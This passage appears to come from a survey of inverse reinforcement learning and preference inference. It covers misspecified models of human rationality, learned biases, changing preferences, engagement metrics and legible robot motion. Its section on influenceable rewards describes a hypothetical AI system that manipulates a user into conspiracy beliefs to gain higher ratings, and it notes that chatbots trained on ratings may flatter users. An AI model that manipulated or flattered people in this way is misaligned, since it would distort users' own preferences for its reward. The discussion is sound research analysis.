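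They also simulate a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to write a tedious paper and writes it on the last day. A rational person would either write it at once or never, so after six days an observer who assumes she is rational, with some noise, is very confident that she doesn't care about the paper. When she does write it, this observer attributes the whole sequence to noise and returns to roughly its initial estimate. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

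Long-term plans also make it risky to choose between models by how well they predict behaviour. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. The theory that they enjoy boring work predicts 99% of their days correctly. A theory with the right goal could predict all of them, but if a small error about how the plan works makes it get two days wrong, it scores worse than the false one. Choosing the more accurate theory then gives the wrong goal, and the mistake becomes visible only when a shortcut appears and the person takes it. The available data make this harder, because online services may record a student reading course notes every night but are less likely to record the exam and the job that the reading was for.

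### When a standard model still gives the right reward

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, work out exactly which errors a model can tolerate. An algorithm looks for a reward that would produce the observed behaviour if its model were right. Let f be the observer's model and g the person's real decision rule, so that a person with reward R behaves according to g(R). For the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models, the inferred reward is guaranteed to be within a distance ε of the true one if and only if

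g(R) = f(t(R))

for some function t that never moves a reward by more than ε. The distance is the one from their work on new environments: 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated.

In other words, the person's bias has to look like a slight change in taste. Someone who slightly overestimates how much they will enjoy their tea may meet this condition. The doughnut buyer does not, because a Boltzmann-rational person who behaved like that would have to prefer doughnuts to the café.

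Misjudging how careful a person is overall is a common error, but it doesn't change how the inferred rewards rank policies. If the person is twice as careful as the observer assumes, every inferred reward will be twice as large as it should be, which leaves the ranking the same. The observer can therefore assume any positive value of β, as long as the person's real β is the same in every situation. If people are careful about some choices and careless about others, an observer who assumes a single β will misjudge how strongly they feel about one kind compared with the other.

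*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) addresses the second case by proposing to lower β where bias is likely. This gives suspect choices less weight but doesn't reverse a systematic error. With β = 0.1, the observer watching the doughnut buyer would still reach odds of 22,000 to 1 for doughnuts, but after fifty days instead of five.

Errors about discounting are much more dangerous. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, none of the three standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5. The only exception is an environment where actions don't affect what happens next. Estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so some error is practically certain.

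Suppose that the tea drinker on the corner has a discount factor of 0.88 but the observer assumes 0.9. The observer then can't rule out that the tea drinker badly wants coffee but dislikes the coffee shop, although someone with that reward and a discount factor of 0.88 would go for coffee. If the observer chooses this reward, a machine that uses it and also plans with 0.9 will still bring tea in the old environment, because the two errors cancel. If someone then corrects the discount factor without inferring the reward again, the machine will start bringing coffee.

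The same limit of 0.5 applies to any error about what actions lead to. Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid, where an attempt to step right is equally likely to end straight to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. Suppose one person gets a reward of 1 for any of these moves, and another gets −1 for moving straight to the right and 2 for either diagonal, which also averages 1. Moves to the left have the same rewards with the signs reversed. On the slippery grid, both people go right. An observer who thinks that steps always land where intended will infer that both like moving right, but on a grid with good grip the second person would go left.

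Finally, Skalse and Abate consider small errors in the observed behaviour, which arise whenever an observer estimates someone's habits from a limited sample. They prove that under any *continuous* model, in which small changes in reward cause only small changes in behaviour, such errors can lead the observer to infer the opposite of the true ranking. For example, if β is 1, a person chooses tea 50.25% of the time when tea is better than coffee by 0.01, and 49.75% of the time when coffee is better by the same amount. A tiny error in the estimated frequency can therefore reverse the inferred ranking.

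Ruling out rewards close to zero doesn't avoid this, since potential shaping can make rewards arbitrarily large without changing what the person does. Still, this result seems less worrying than the other two. Someone who is nearly indifferent loses little if a machine brings the wrong drink. But the loss could be serious if the person's choices were nearly random because they were careless about something that mattered to them.

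### Why more hopeful results are also true

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) first consider actions on a continuous scale, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any model of human behaviour and any finite set of demonstrations, they construct a decision rule that is arbitrarily close to the model, yet the inferred reward is badly wrong if the person actually follows that rule. The rule raises the probability of exactly the actions in the data. A driver who had turned the wheel by 12.3 degrees, for example, would have to be far more likely to choose that angle than 12.4 degrees, and Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist.

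They then prove a more useful bound. Let θ* be the numbers that describe the true reward, θ̃ the numbers the observer infers, π* the person's real policy and π̃ the observer's model of it. On average over possible sets of demonstrations,

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

The left side is the squared error in the reward. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged here over the situations the person encounters. If the bound holds, improving the model of the person steadily lowers the limit on the error in the reward.

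The constant c comes from an assumption called *strong log-concavity*. As the reward numbers vary, the logarithm of each action's probability must have a single peak and curve downwards at a rate of at least c. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as some reward rises can't become more attractive again as that reward rises further. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better shouldn't turn them towards vanilla. But the assumption can fail even in very simple problems. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which moving up is best when a certain reward is low or high, but not when it is in between.

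Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for a person who is too short-sighted or has false beliefs about the effects of actions. The bound is a multiple of the size of the bias, and it can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.88, it is about 6.7. For comparison, the divergence between choosing tea 73% of the time and choosing at random is only 0.11. The bounds imply that the error vanishes as the model approaches the truth, but not that a fairly good model is good enough.

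The experiments are more encouraging. In Lunar Lander, a simple video game, the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the observer has to infer the pad's position from how the player flies. Hong and colleagues collected flights from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate these players, then gave the observer a series of models that mixed this program with near-perfect play. The more the model resembled the real players, the closer the inferred position was to the true one, and they saw no sign that small errors in the model caused large errors in the inferred reward. They found the same pattern with simulated biases. However, in *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan found that large errors in the model can make inference worse than no inference at all.

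The hopeful results don't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorems, mainly because Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best. This excludes the lookalikes that the theorems about discounting and dynamics depend on. Suppose the observer on the corner knows that coffee is worth nothing, and the only unknown is θ, the reward for each step spent in the tea shop. Going for tea is then worth θ/(1 − γ). An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 when it is really 0.88 will infer a θ that is about 17% too low, but will still bring tea. The same error is dangerous only if the observer can't rule out that the person wants coffee and hates the shop.

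The two papers also measure error differently. If tea is better by 0.01 and the observer infers that coffee is better by 0.01, Hong and colleagues count a small error because the numbers are close, while Skalse and Abate count the largest possible error because the ranking is reversed. Hong and colleagues also bound the average error over possible demonstrations, whereas Skalse and Abate ask what an observer can guarantee.

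Skalse and Abate object that in most real problems many rewards fit the data equally well, and that nobody has shown when log-concavity should hold. They agree that restricting the possible rewards could remove some of their negative results, but only if the true reward is still allowed. That is easy to ensure when the only unknown is the position of a landing pad, but we don't know what restriction would ensure it when the reward covers everything a person cares about.

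Some decisions are also more revealing than others. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, such as whether a doctor should treat a patient who may be ill. The observer tries to infer how the person trades off the two possible mistakes. When the evidence is clear, doctors with quite different priorities make the same decision, but in doubtful cases their decisions differ. The paper proves that greater uncertainty makes the trade-off easier to identify, and that it can allow exact identification even when the decision-maker is not optimal. As with the landing pad, the observer already knows almost everything about the form of the reward.

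### Learning the biases from data

If researchers can't list every human bias, perhaps a machine could learn them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using a neural network as the decision rule. Training can either adjust the network to fit someone's behaviour or hold the network fixed and adjust the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that this can't work without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, and add one of two others. The first assumption is that the person is close to optimal. They train the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjust the network and the reward together to fit the person's behaviour. Because the network starts near optimality, it is unlikely to end up at the reversed rule, which pursues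 the opposite reward as badly as possible. The second assumption is that the observer knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks. The observer learns the person's biases from those tasks and uses them to infer the reward in the rest.

They tested both versions on simulated agents in small mazes with seven rewarding or unpleasant squares. Some agents were optimal, and others were short-sighted, over- or underconfident, or hyperbolic discounters of the naive or sophisticated kind. Each kind also had a noisy version. The score is how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred reward:

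| How the network got its decision rule | Average score |
|---|---|
| assumed an optimal agent | 67.0% |
| assumed a Boltzmann-rational agent | 79.7% |
| learned it, starting near optimality | 86.4% |
| learned it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| learned it without either assumption | 2.6% |

Learning the biases therefore gained 7 to 10 percentage points over the better of the two fixed assumptions. The last row is what one would expect from pursuing a random reward, which confirms that the impossibility theorem matters in practice. Shah told Filan he had expected that knowing the reward for some tasks (in this experiment, 7,000 of 8,000 mazes) would make the problem much easier, and was surprised that it helped so little.

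The gain is also smaller than it looks, because the network was a poor planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an almost exact calculation of optimal behaviour, the score for an optimal agent rose from less than 90% to 98.1%. This calculation also beat both learning methods on all five kinds of biased agent without noise, although it didn't account for their biases. It did far worse on most of the noisy agents, scoring only 8.7% on two kinds. In these mazes, planning accurately and allowing for noise often mattered more than modelling the bias. That may be partly because, as Shah explained to Filan, finding the most valuable square was usually enough for a good score.

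Better networks would reduce the planning problem, and larger collections of human choices now exist, such as the one Centaur learned from. Many of those choices were made in tasks where the experimenters set the payouts. If participants wanted those payouts, the data are roughly what the version with known rewards needs. Using them elsewhere would also require people to make the same kinds of mistake outside the laboratory as inside it. Shah and colleagues call their own version of that assumption very strong, because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. Someone's errors in a two-minute gambling game may reveal little about how they misjudge a career or a marriage.

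## Preferences that conflict, change or fall short of values

Methods for inferring a reward, even those that also learn a person's biases, usually assume that the person has a single, unchanging reward function. On this view, the doughnut buyer really prefers the café and makes a mistake at the shop door. But the buyer might have two conflicting sets of preferences, and someone who eats doughnuts every day may eventually stop wanting the café. Even a complete list of preferences might not capture what this person values.

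### When more time means less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. Online platforms are in the host's position when they use clicks and viewing time to decide what to show people.

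Their model splits the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user looks at one item after another. While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth v to it on average and costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability q. Once it has had enough, it wants to leave, but with probability p the latest item hooks the impulsive self, which moves on to the next one automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's *moreishness*. On average, a visit then gives

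items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items the reflective self wanted, and the second covers the ones it didn't. If the expected benefit is negative, the reflective self stays away altogether. With v = 1.5 and W = 1, for example:

| Content | Items viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| starting point (q = 0.9, p = 0) | 10 | 5 |
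| interesting for longer (q = 0.929, p = 0) | 14 | 7 |
| more moreish (q = 0.9, p = 0.8) | 14 | 1 |
| more moreish still (q = 0.9, p = 0.85) | 0 | 0 |

A platform that sees visits lengthen from 10 items to 14 can't tell from this whether its users are better off or much worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only the content's moreishness varies, viewing time is highest at the level where users get no benefit. A platform that keeps making its content more moreish because viewing time keeps rising will therefore reduce the benefit to nothing, and if it goes further, users will suddenly quit.

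Moreish content may also be more enjoyable, so it isn't always bad. If v rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + p, the benefit peaks at about 9.7, with visits of 12 items. Further increases in moreishness can stretch visits to 24 items, but the benefit then falls to zero. Revealed preference works well in this model when p is 0 and the value of each item is fixed, since longer visits then always mean more benefit.

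The platform in the model is well-meaning, and goes wrong only because it can observe how long people spend on it but not how much they benefit. It might do better to track whether people come back, because the reflective self decides whether to visit. Return visits would be less informative for people who open an app out of habit.

Kleinberg and colleagues make the normative assumption that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones, much as Evans and colleagues side with what the doughnut buyer wanted when setting out. The assumption seems reasonable for potato chips, but some people plan their evenings too strictly and are glad when something distracts them.

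### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with what its users said they wanted. In 2023 the ranking relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or spending two minutes on it.

In February of that year, 806 users in the United States installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter had ranked for them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it. Because users choose whom to follow, the chronological tweets show what those choices alone would have produced. The table gives the effect of Twitter's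 ranking relative to them, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Effect of Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|
| anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
| reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| wanting to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

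Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with this ranking than with the chronological one. Yet participants in the audit only slightly preferred its tweets overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Kleinberg and colleagues' model would explain this if angry political tweets are moreish, although the audit didn't measure how long participants would have spent on each tweet. The slight overall preference also suggests that engagement is a fair guide to what people want from much of the rest of their feed.

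Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each participant from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the participant's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. So what people say they want can also be biased, or at least conflict with what many would consider good for public debate.

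This result might change with more tweets to choose from, since the researchers had only about twenty per person and half of those came from Twitter's ranking. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell a lot and the share of tweets from the reader's own side did not rise. That ranking adds the researchers' judgement about hostility to the users' preferences. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

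### Rewards that a machine can change

The audit recorded what people wanted at one moment. A system that someone uses for years might change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to allow for this. It adds a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the transitions become P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so the machine's action can change the person's reward function as well as the world.

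In their example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and rates the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. If the system then does nothing, he returns to his original preferences. Counting doing nothing as 0, here is how ten conspiracy theories in a row would score:

| Whose ratings count | Ten conspiracy theories | Doing nothing |
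|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at each moment | +800 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +1,000 | 0 |

A system that counts Bob's satisfaction at each moment will accept one bad rating to get nine good ones. Counting it this way seems natural, since he is the one living through each moment. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in simple cases with two possible reward functions, a system that can permanently change a person into someone it can satisfy better will do so whenever it plans far enough ahead. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximise long-run engagement have this incentive, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time.

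Counting only the final ratings assumes that people judge best in hindsight. This gives the system even more freedom, because Bob's initial objection no longer counts and the system benefits from converting him after a single conspiracy theory. Carroll and colleagues see a similar incentive when developers train chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers. This incentive could help explain why chatbots flatter their users.

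Following Bob's initial preferences protects him here, but only because he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, a system that follows his initial preferences will keep him one, and will convert him back if he recovers. Such a system can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. The system gets him to become a poet and remain one, although he now rates every step at −10.

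Making Bob's state of mind part of the state s, with one reward function that depends on it, doesn't avoid the choice. The usual sum of rewards would then count Bob's rating at each moment, which favours converting him. Making the system short-sighted would protect Bob, because by those ratings the conversion brings a benefit only from the third step. But short-sightedness does harm in other cases. A system that looks one step ahead will choose clickbait, which gets a good rating now but loses the user's trust later.

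Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either allows influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be much use. The safest objective accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person could come to have. In Bob's case, the only policy that meets this condition is doing nothing.

Better inference would not solve this problem, because the example already assumes that the system knows all of Bob's reward functions. The numbers alone don't determine which reward functions should count. Suppose −100 is instead how much someone dreads their first exercise class, and +100 is how much they come to enjoy later ones. The calculation is the same, but many people would now want the system to go ahead.

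One response is to aim for what people would want if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this works when preferences change because someone has learned something. But preferences also change when people take up new ways of life or adapt to oppressive circumstances, and the later preferences may then be no better informed than the earlier ones.

Bob and the poet are invented examples, and it is uncertain how much real systems change what people want. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which altering the feed changed the emotions people expressed. But Milli and colleagues cite a study in which changing the ranking on Facebook and Instagram had no significant effect on political polarisation over periods of up to three months. Neither experiment provides much evidence about the effects of an assistant that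 someone confides in every day.

### How interaction with AI creates preferences

Kanwal and Tran argue that people form their preferences partly by interacting with tools, other people and now AI. They distinguish several layers of preference, from immediate wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to abstract values, all of which can change. Even asking about a preference can affect it. People view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the two rates are equivalent. A chatbot that offers a user three options may therefore help create the preference it records.

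If so, a system cannot realistically avoid all influence, and Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how it may change a person. Their model resembles Carroll and colleagues', but it separates beliefs from preferences. It also separates the system's actions from the way it presents them, which designers control. The system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being within these limits. For example, it must not cause too much conflict between layers, as when someone takes on more work to support their family and ends up neglecting them.

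Kanwal and Tran also require that the person, looking back at the end, would not prefer another course that was readily available. By itself, this would allow the system to convert Bob, because the converted Bob is pleased with the result. They want further protections against manipulation and false beliefs, which might prevent such cases. But someone has to decide what counts as manipulation and how much conflict is too much, and Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a sketch for others to develop.

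### Why preferences may be a poor stand-in for values

Researchers who want AI to serve human values often treat preferences and values as the same thing. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on the subject for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences in place of values, and 53% treated values as static. The first two figures are more reliable than the third, because pairs of readers agreed on whether a paper treated values as static only 51% of the time. The sample may also overstate the reliance on preferences, because every paper in it cites at least one of four influential works, most of them about training AI with human feedback.

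Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that preference is a *thin* concept, because it captures only that someone ranks one option above another. *Thick* concepts such as honesty, health and beauty describe a thing as well as evaluate it. People form their preferences using thick concepts, so a machine that knows only the resulting ranking may not be able to extend it to new options in a way those people would endorse.

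*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who puts their career before their relationships. The choice looks the same whether it comes from ambition or social pressure. If this person moved to a city where nobody expected them to succeed, they would keep putting their career first if they were ambitious, but might not if they had been responding to pressure. Different rewards can likewise fit the same behaviour in one environment and predict different behaviour in another, though in this example the missing information is the person's reason for choosing. Sen's dinner guest, who left the last apple out of politeness, raises the same difficulty.

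Some values may also be impossible to measure on a single scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a choice between staying in a democracy while facing a severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A person might rank neither option above the other without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, adding a hundred dollars a year to one should decide the choice, but it probably wouldn't. A single reward function can't represent this. If such people chose each country half the time, an observer using the Boltzmann rule would infer that they valued the options equally and that the extra hundred dollars should make one option better.

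Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling decisions in three steps instead. A person evaluates the options by each relevant value, weighs those evaluations against each other as far as possible, and then acts on the resulting ranking, which may have gaps. They doubt that behaviour alone would reveal the separate values, and suggest that language models could help, because these models have learned much about how people use words like "honest" and "helpful".

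Edelman and colleagues point out that preference purification relies on judgements from outside the theory, such as what counts as full information. Even choosing which questions to ask requires some idea of what values are. For example, to find out whether someone cares about integrity, a researcher has to know that the person's choices between telling the truth and being kind are relevant.

Edelman and colleagues recommend *thick models of value*, which represent values in a structured form, along with the reasons for them. Such a model should distinguish values from addictions and passing fads, represent shared norms as well as individual wishes, and apply values to new situations. An assistant with such a model might work out that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy, not simply the longest possible life. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly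 theoretical, with few implementations.

### The case for preferences

On Hausman's account, preferences already include moral commitments. One argument for relying on preferences is that they leave the judgement to the person. A machine that follows them doesn't have to decide whether someone has a good enough reason for putting their career first. A thick model does have to make such distinctions, and Edelman and colleagues want it to recognise what most people would accept as legitimate values. They don't want to impose particular values on anyone, but this standard could misclassify unusual ones. It might treat a hermit or a chess obsessive as someone with a problem, even if that person had thought carefully for years about how to live.

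Preferences are also easier to measure. An observer can test a model of someone's preferences on choices that weren't used to build it, as Ziebart and colleagues did with taxi routes. It is less clear how to test a thick model of values. When Smart and colleagues judged whether papers treated values as thin or thick, pairs of readers agreed on only 52.8% of them. Classifying papers differs from learning a person's values, but the low agreement suggests the distinction is not yet precise enough to train a machine on.

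The Twitter audit suggests that engagement is sometimes the wrong thing to measure, and then it doesn't help that engagement is easy to measure. Milli and colleagues could detect this problem only by measuring another kind of preference, the kind users stated. Their evidence therefore supports using better measures of preference at least as much as it supports replacing preferences with something else.

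For narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, the two sides largely agree that a single reward can work. For a general assistant that helps someone over many years, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have it aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, using preferences only as evidence. A good assistant doesn't assume that preferences in one setting carry over to another, and it refuses to harm other people. In the decision about emigrating, it would explain the options and leave the choice to the person.

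A good assistant in this sense would also let people's values develop without manipulating them. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave society to decide the standards, and whoever writes them would still have to say how converting Bob differs from getting someone to their first exercise class.

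## Why better planning can reveal less about goals

Inferring what someone wants can be difficult even if their preferences never change and the observer knows their decision rule. An action is evidence about a goal only to the extent that the agent would have acted differently with another goal. For a good planner, the same action is often best for many goals, so being good at getting what one wants does not necessarily make one's goals easier to infer.

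Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, and an observer wants to know whether the utility gap is 0.5, 1 or 2. A perfect maximiser chooses tea every time in all three cases, while a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 chooses it 62%, 73% or 88% of the time. After seeing the Boltzmann-rational person make 100 choices, an observer who knows β and picks the best-fitting gap will be right about 90% of the time. The observer can only guess the maximiser's gap, even after 100 choices, because all three gaps predict the same choices.

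*Mutual information* measures how much a policy π reveals about the unknown numbers θ in the reward function:

I(θ; π) = H(θ) − H(θ | π)

H(θ) is the *entropy* of θ, −Σ p log p, which measures the observer's uncertainty before seeing any behaviour. H(θ | π) is the average uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the policy. With three equally likely gaps, the initial uncertainty is log 3, or 1.10 in natural logarithms. Knowing the maximiser's policy removes none of it, while knowing the Boltzmann-rational policy removes all of it, because each gap produces a different frequency of choices. A single choice by the Boltzmann-rational agent removes only about 0.03 on average, so the observer needs to see many.

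A maximiser's choices reveal a ranking quickly, but not how strong the preference is. Suppose we want to know whether someone prefers tea by 1 or coffee by 1. One choice by a maximiser removes all the uncertainty, 0.69 nats, while one choice by a Boltzmann-rational person removes 0.11 nats.

### Simulated people with biases

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan study how much various biases reveal about a person's goals. They simulate people because researchers can't choose which bias a real person has. Researchers also can't check an inferred reward against a real person's true reward, since they would have to infer that too.

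They start from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state to a perfect planner:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

In words, a state is worth as much as the best action available there. Changing one part of the equation produces a bias, and an adjustable number sets how strong it is:

| Bias | What changes in the equation |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | an average weighted towards better actions replaces the maximum |
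| illusion of control | the likeliest outcome of an action seems more certain than it is |
| optimism or pessimism | good outcomes seem more or less likely than they are |
| loss aversion | large amounts count for less than their face value, and losses can count for more than gains |
| focus on peaks | the best moment matters more than the sum |
| steep discounting | γ is too low |
| short horizon | the person looks only a fixed number of steps ahead |
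| hyperbolic discounting | a hyperbolic formula replaces multiplication by γ |

The first tests used 20 randomly generated environments with ten states and two actions each. Three of the states each carried a reward at one of four levels, which gives 64 candidate reward functions. The observer knew the person's bias and its exact strength, watched 3, 15 or 30 steps, and updated the probability of each candidate. Chan and colleagues scored the observer's inference by −log P(true reward), averaged over many trials. A lower score is better, and an observer who has learned nothing scores log 64, about 4.2.

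With 30 steps, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the observer did better than with a perfect planner. Optimism helped most, followed by too weak a sense of control, where the person treated an action's possible outcomes as almost equally likely, and then by Boltzmann noise with β = 10. This comparison used the best strength for each bias. Many other strengths made inference worse, especially the extreme ones, so the result doesn't show that biased people are generally easier to read.

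A small grid shows where the extra information comes from. The person walks on ice between holes, slips sideways 20% of the time, and can reach two rewards worth between 0 and 4. Suppose one is worth 4 and the other either 1 or 0. A perfect planner takes a detour round a hole to the larger reward in both cases. Someone who looks only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0, so the observer can distinguish the two cases. In some positions near a hole, a perfect planner steps away whichever reward is larger, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, revealing which it is.

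### The driver who planned too well

Chan and colleagues then tried a more realistic task, in which a simulated driver tries to merge into the right-hand lane between two slower cars while keeping up speed. The observer has to work out which of four weights the driver puts on speed. The driver plans a few steps ahead, takes the first step, then plans again.

| Steps planned ahead | Information gained | Similarity of inferred and true reward |
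|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 |

The observer could gain at most log 4, or 1.386. Drivers who plan seven steps ahead merge between the two cars however much they care about speed, so the observer learns almost nothing. Drivers who plan three or five steps ahead also merge if they care little about speed, but if they care enough, they go off the road to overtake the car in front. The information gained matches what one would expect from sorting the four weights by these two manoeuvres, which gives about 0.69 if the weights split into two pairs and about 0.56 if one is separated from the other three.

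The similarity scores come from a second method, which returns a single estimate of all the reward's weights. A score of 1 means that the estimated weights are in the right proportions. Chan and colleagues started the search at the true weights to keep it from getting stuck, but for the seven-step driver it still ended far from them. A car that used the resulting estimate as its reward still did fairly well on the same task, scoring 0.856 on a scale where 0 is driving straight ahead at constant speed and 1 is the best possible drive. The missing information would matter more in different traffic, where the best manoeuvre might depend on how much the driver cares about speed.

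### How large the effect can be

Chan and colleagues prove that, for any size, there is an environment in which an observer can learn nothing about the reward from a perfect planner but can identify it exactly from a planner that is irrational in a predictable way. In the environment they use, one action gives a reward of θ, a positive number, and all other actions give none. A perfect planner always takes the rewarded action, whatever the value of θ. The irrational planner follows a different policy for each value of θ, so its behaviour identifies the value. Ten states and two actions allow 1,024 policies, enough to identify 1,024 different rewards. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of irrationality is artificial.

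Their other main proposition concerns the Boltzmann rule and extends the tea example to any number of possible gaps. A perfect planner's choices again reveal nothing about the size of the gap, while the complete Boltzmann-rational policy identifies it exactly. But an observer may need an enormous number of choices to estimate that policy. With β = 1, someone who prefers tea by 10 chooses coffee about once in 22,000 choices, and someone who prefers tea by 11 does so about once in 60,000.

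Too much noise also destroys information, so choices reveal the most when the person is somewhere between careless and perfect. With the three possible gaps from the tea example, a single choice gives about 0.03 on average when β is 1, but only 0.0005 when β is 0.1 and 0.002 when β is 10.

Chan and colleagues also construct a case in which a machine needs information that a perfect planner's choices don't reveal. At first, one action always gives a reward of θ, a positive whole number, and the other always gives −1. A perfect planner takes the first action whatever the value of θ. Then the environment changes so that the first action gives 0, and the second gives θ with a probability of 40% and −1 otherwise. The second action's average reward is now −0.2 if θ is 1 and +0.2 if θ is 2, so a machine that had watched only the perfect planner's earlier choices wouldn't know whether to take it.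 The occasional mistakes of a Boltzmann-rational person would have revealed θ.

### When the observer assumes the wrong bias

These gains depend on the observer knowing how the person goes wrong. Chan and colleagues repeated the experiments with an observer who assumed Boltzmann noise with β = 10 for everyone. This mistake did much more harm than any difference between the biases had made when the observer modelled them correctly. For some biases, the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep the prior.

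An observer can do worse than the prior by becoming confident in the wrong reward. With 64 equally likely candidates, the true one starts with a probability of 1 in 64 and a score of 4.2. If misleading evidence lowers that probability to 1 in 1,000, the score worsens to 6.9. In the grid, a person who can look only four steps ahead may walk to a small reward because the large one is more than four steps away. An observer who assumes Boltzmann noise concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

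A roughly correct model was often enough to avoid the worst of this harm. Observers who knew the type of bias but not its strength did better in many cases than those who assumed Boltzmann noise. So did observers who mistook a short horizon for steep discounting, or the reverse. This fits Hong and colleagues' finding that inference improved steadily as the observer's model came closer to real players of Lunar Lander. But an observer still needs a precise model to learn more from a biased person than from a perfect planner. Nobody knows real people's biases precisely, so with them the harm from a wrong model seems more pressing than the chance to learn more from their biases.

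### Efficient and legible motion

An agent can also reveal its goal by being slightly inefficient on purpose. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish predictable robot movements from legible ones. A movement is *predictable* if it is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect, which is usually the most efficient movement. It is *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. A robot reaching for one of two neighbouring objects moves predictably by going straight to it, but for much of the way an observer can't tell which object it is reaching for. It moves more legibly by first swinging away from the other object.

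Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, model mathematically how an observer infers a goal from movement. Their observer expects efficient movement but allows for departures from it, using Ziebart's rule that a path's probability falls exponentially with its cost. The observer then applies Bayes' rule to the part of the path seen so far.

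For a worked example, let cost be distance, and put the two objects 2 units apart on the far side of a table 4 units deep. The hand starts in the middle of the near side, equally far from both. If we approximate the observer's sums over all possible paths by the shortest ones, the odds that the hand is going to the right-hand object are exp(d_left − d_right), where the d's are the distances still to go. Here are three ways of reaching for the right-hand object:

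| Distance right of centre when halfway across | Total path length | Probability the observer gives the right-hand object at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (straight path) | 4.12 | 61% |
| 1 | 4.24 | 70% |
| 2 | 5.06 | 80% |

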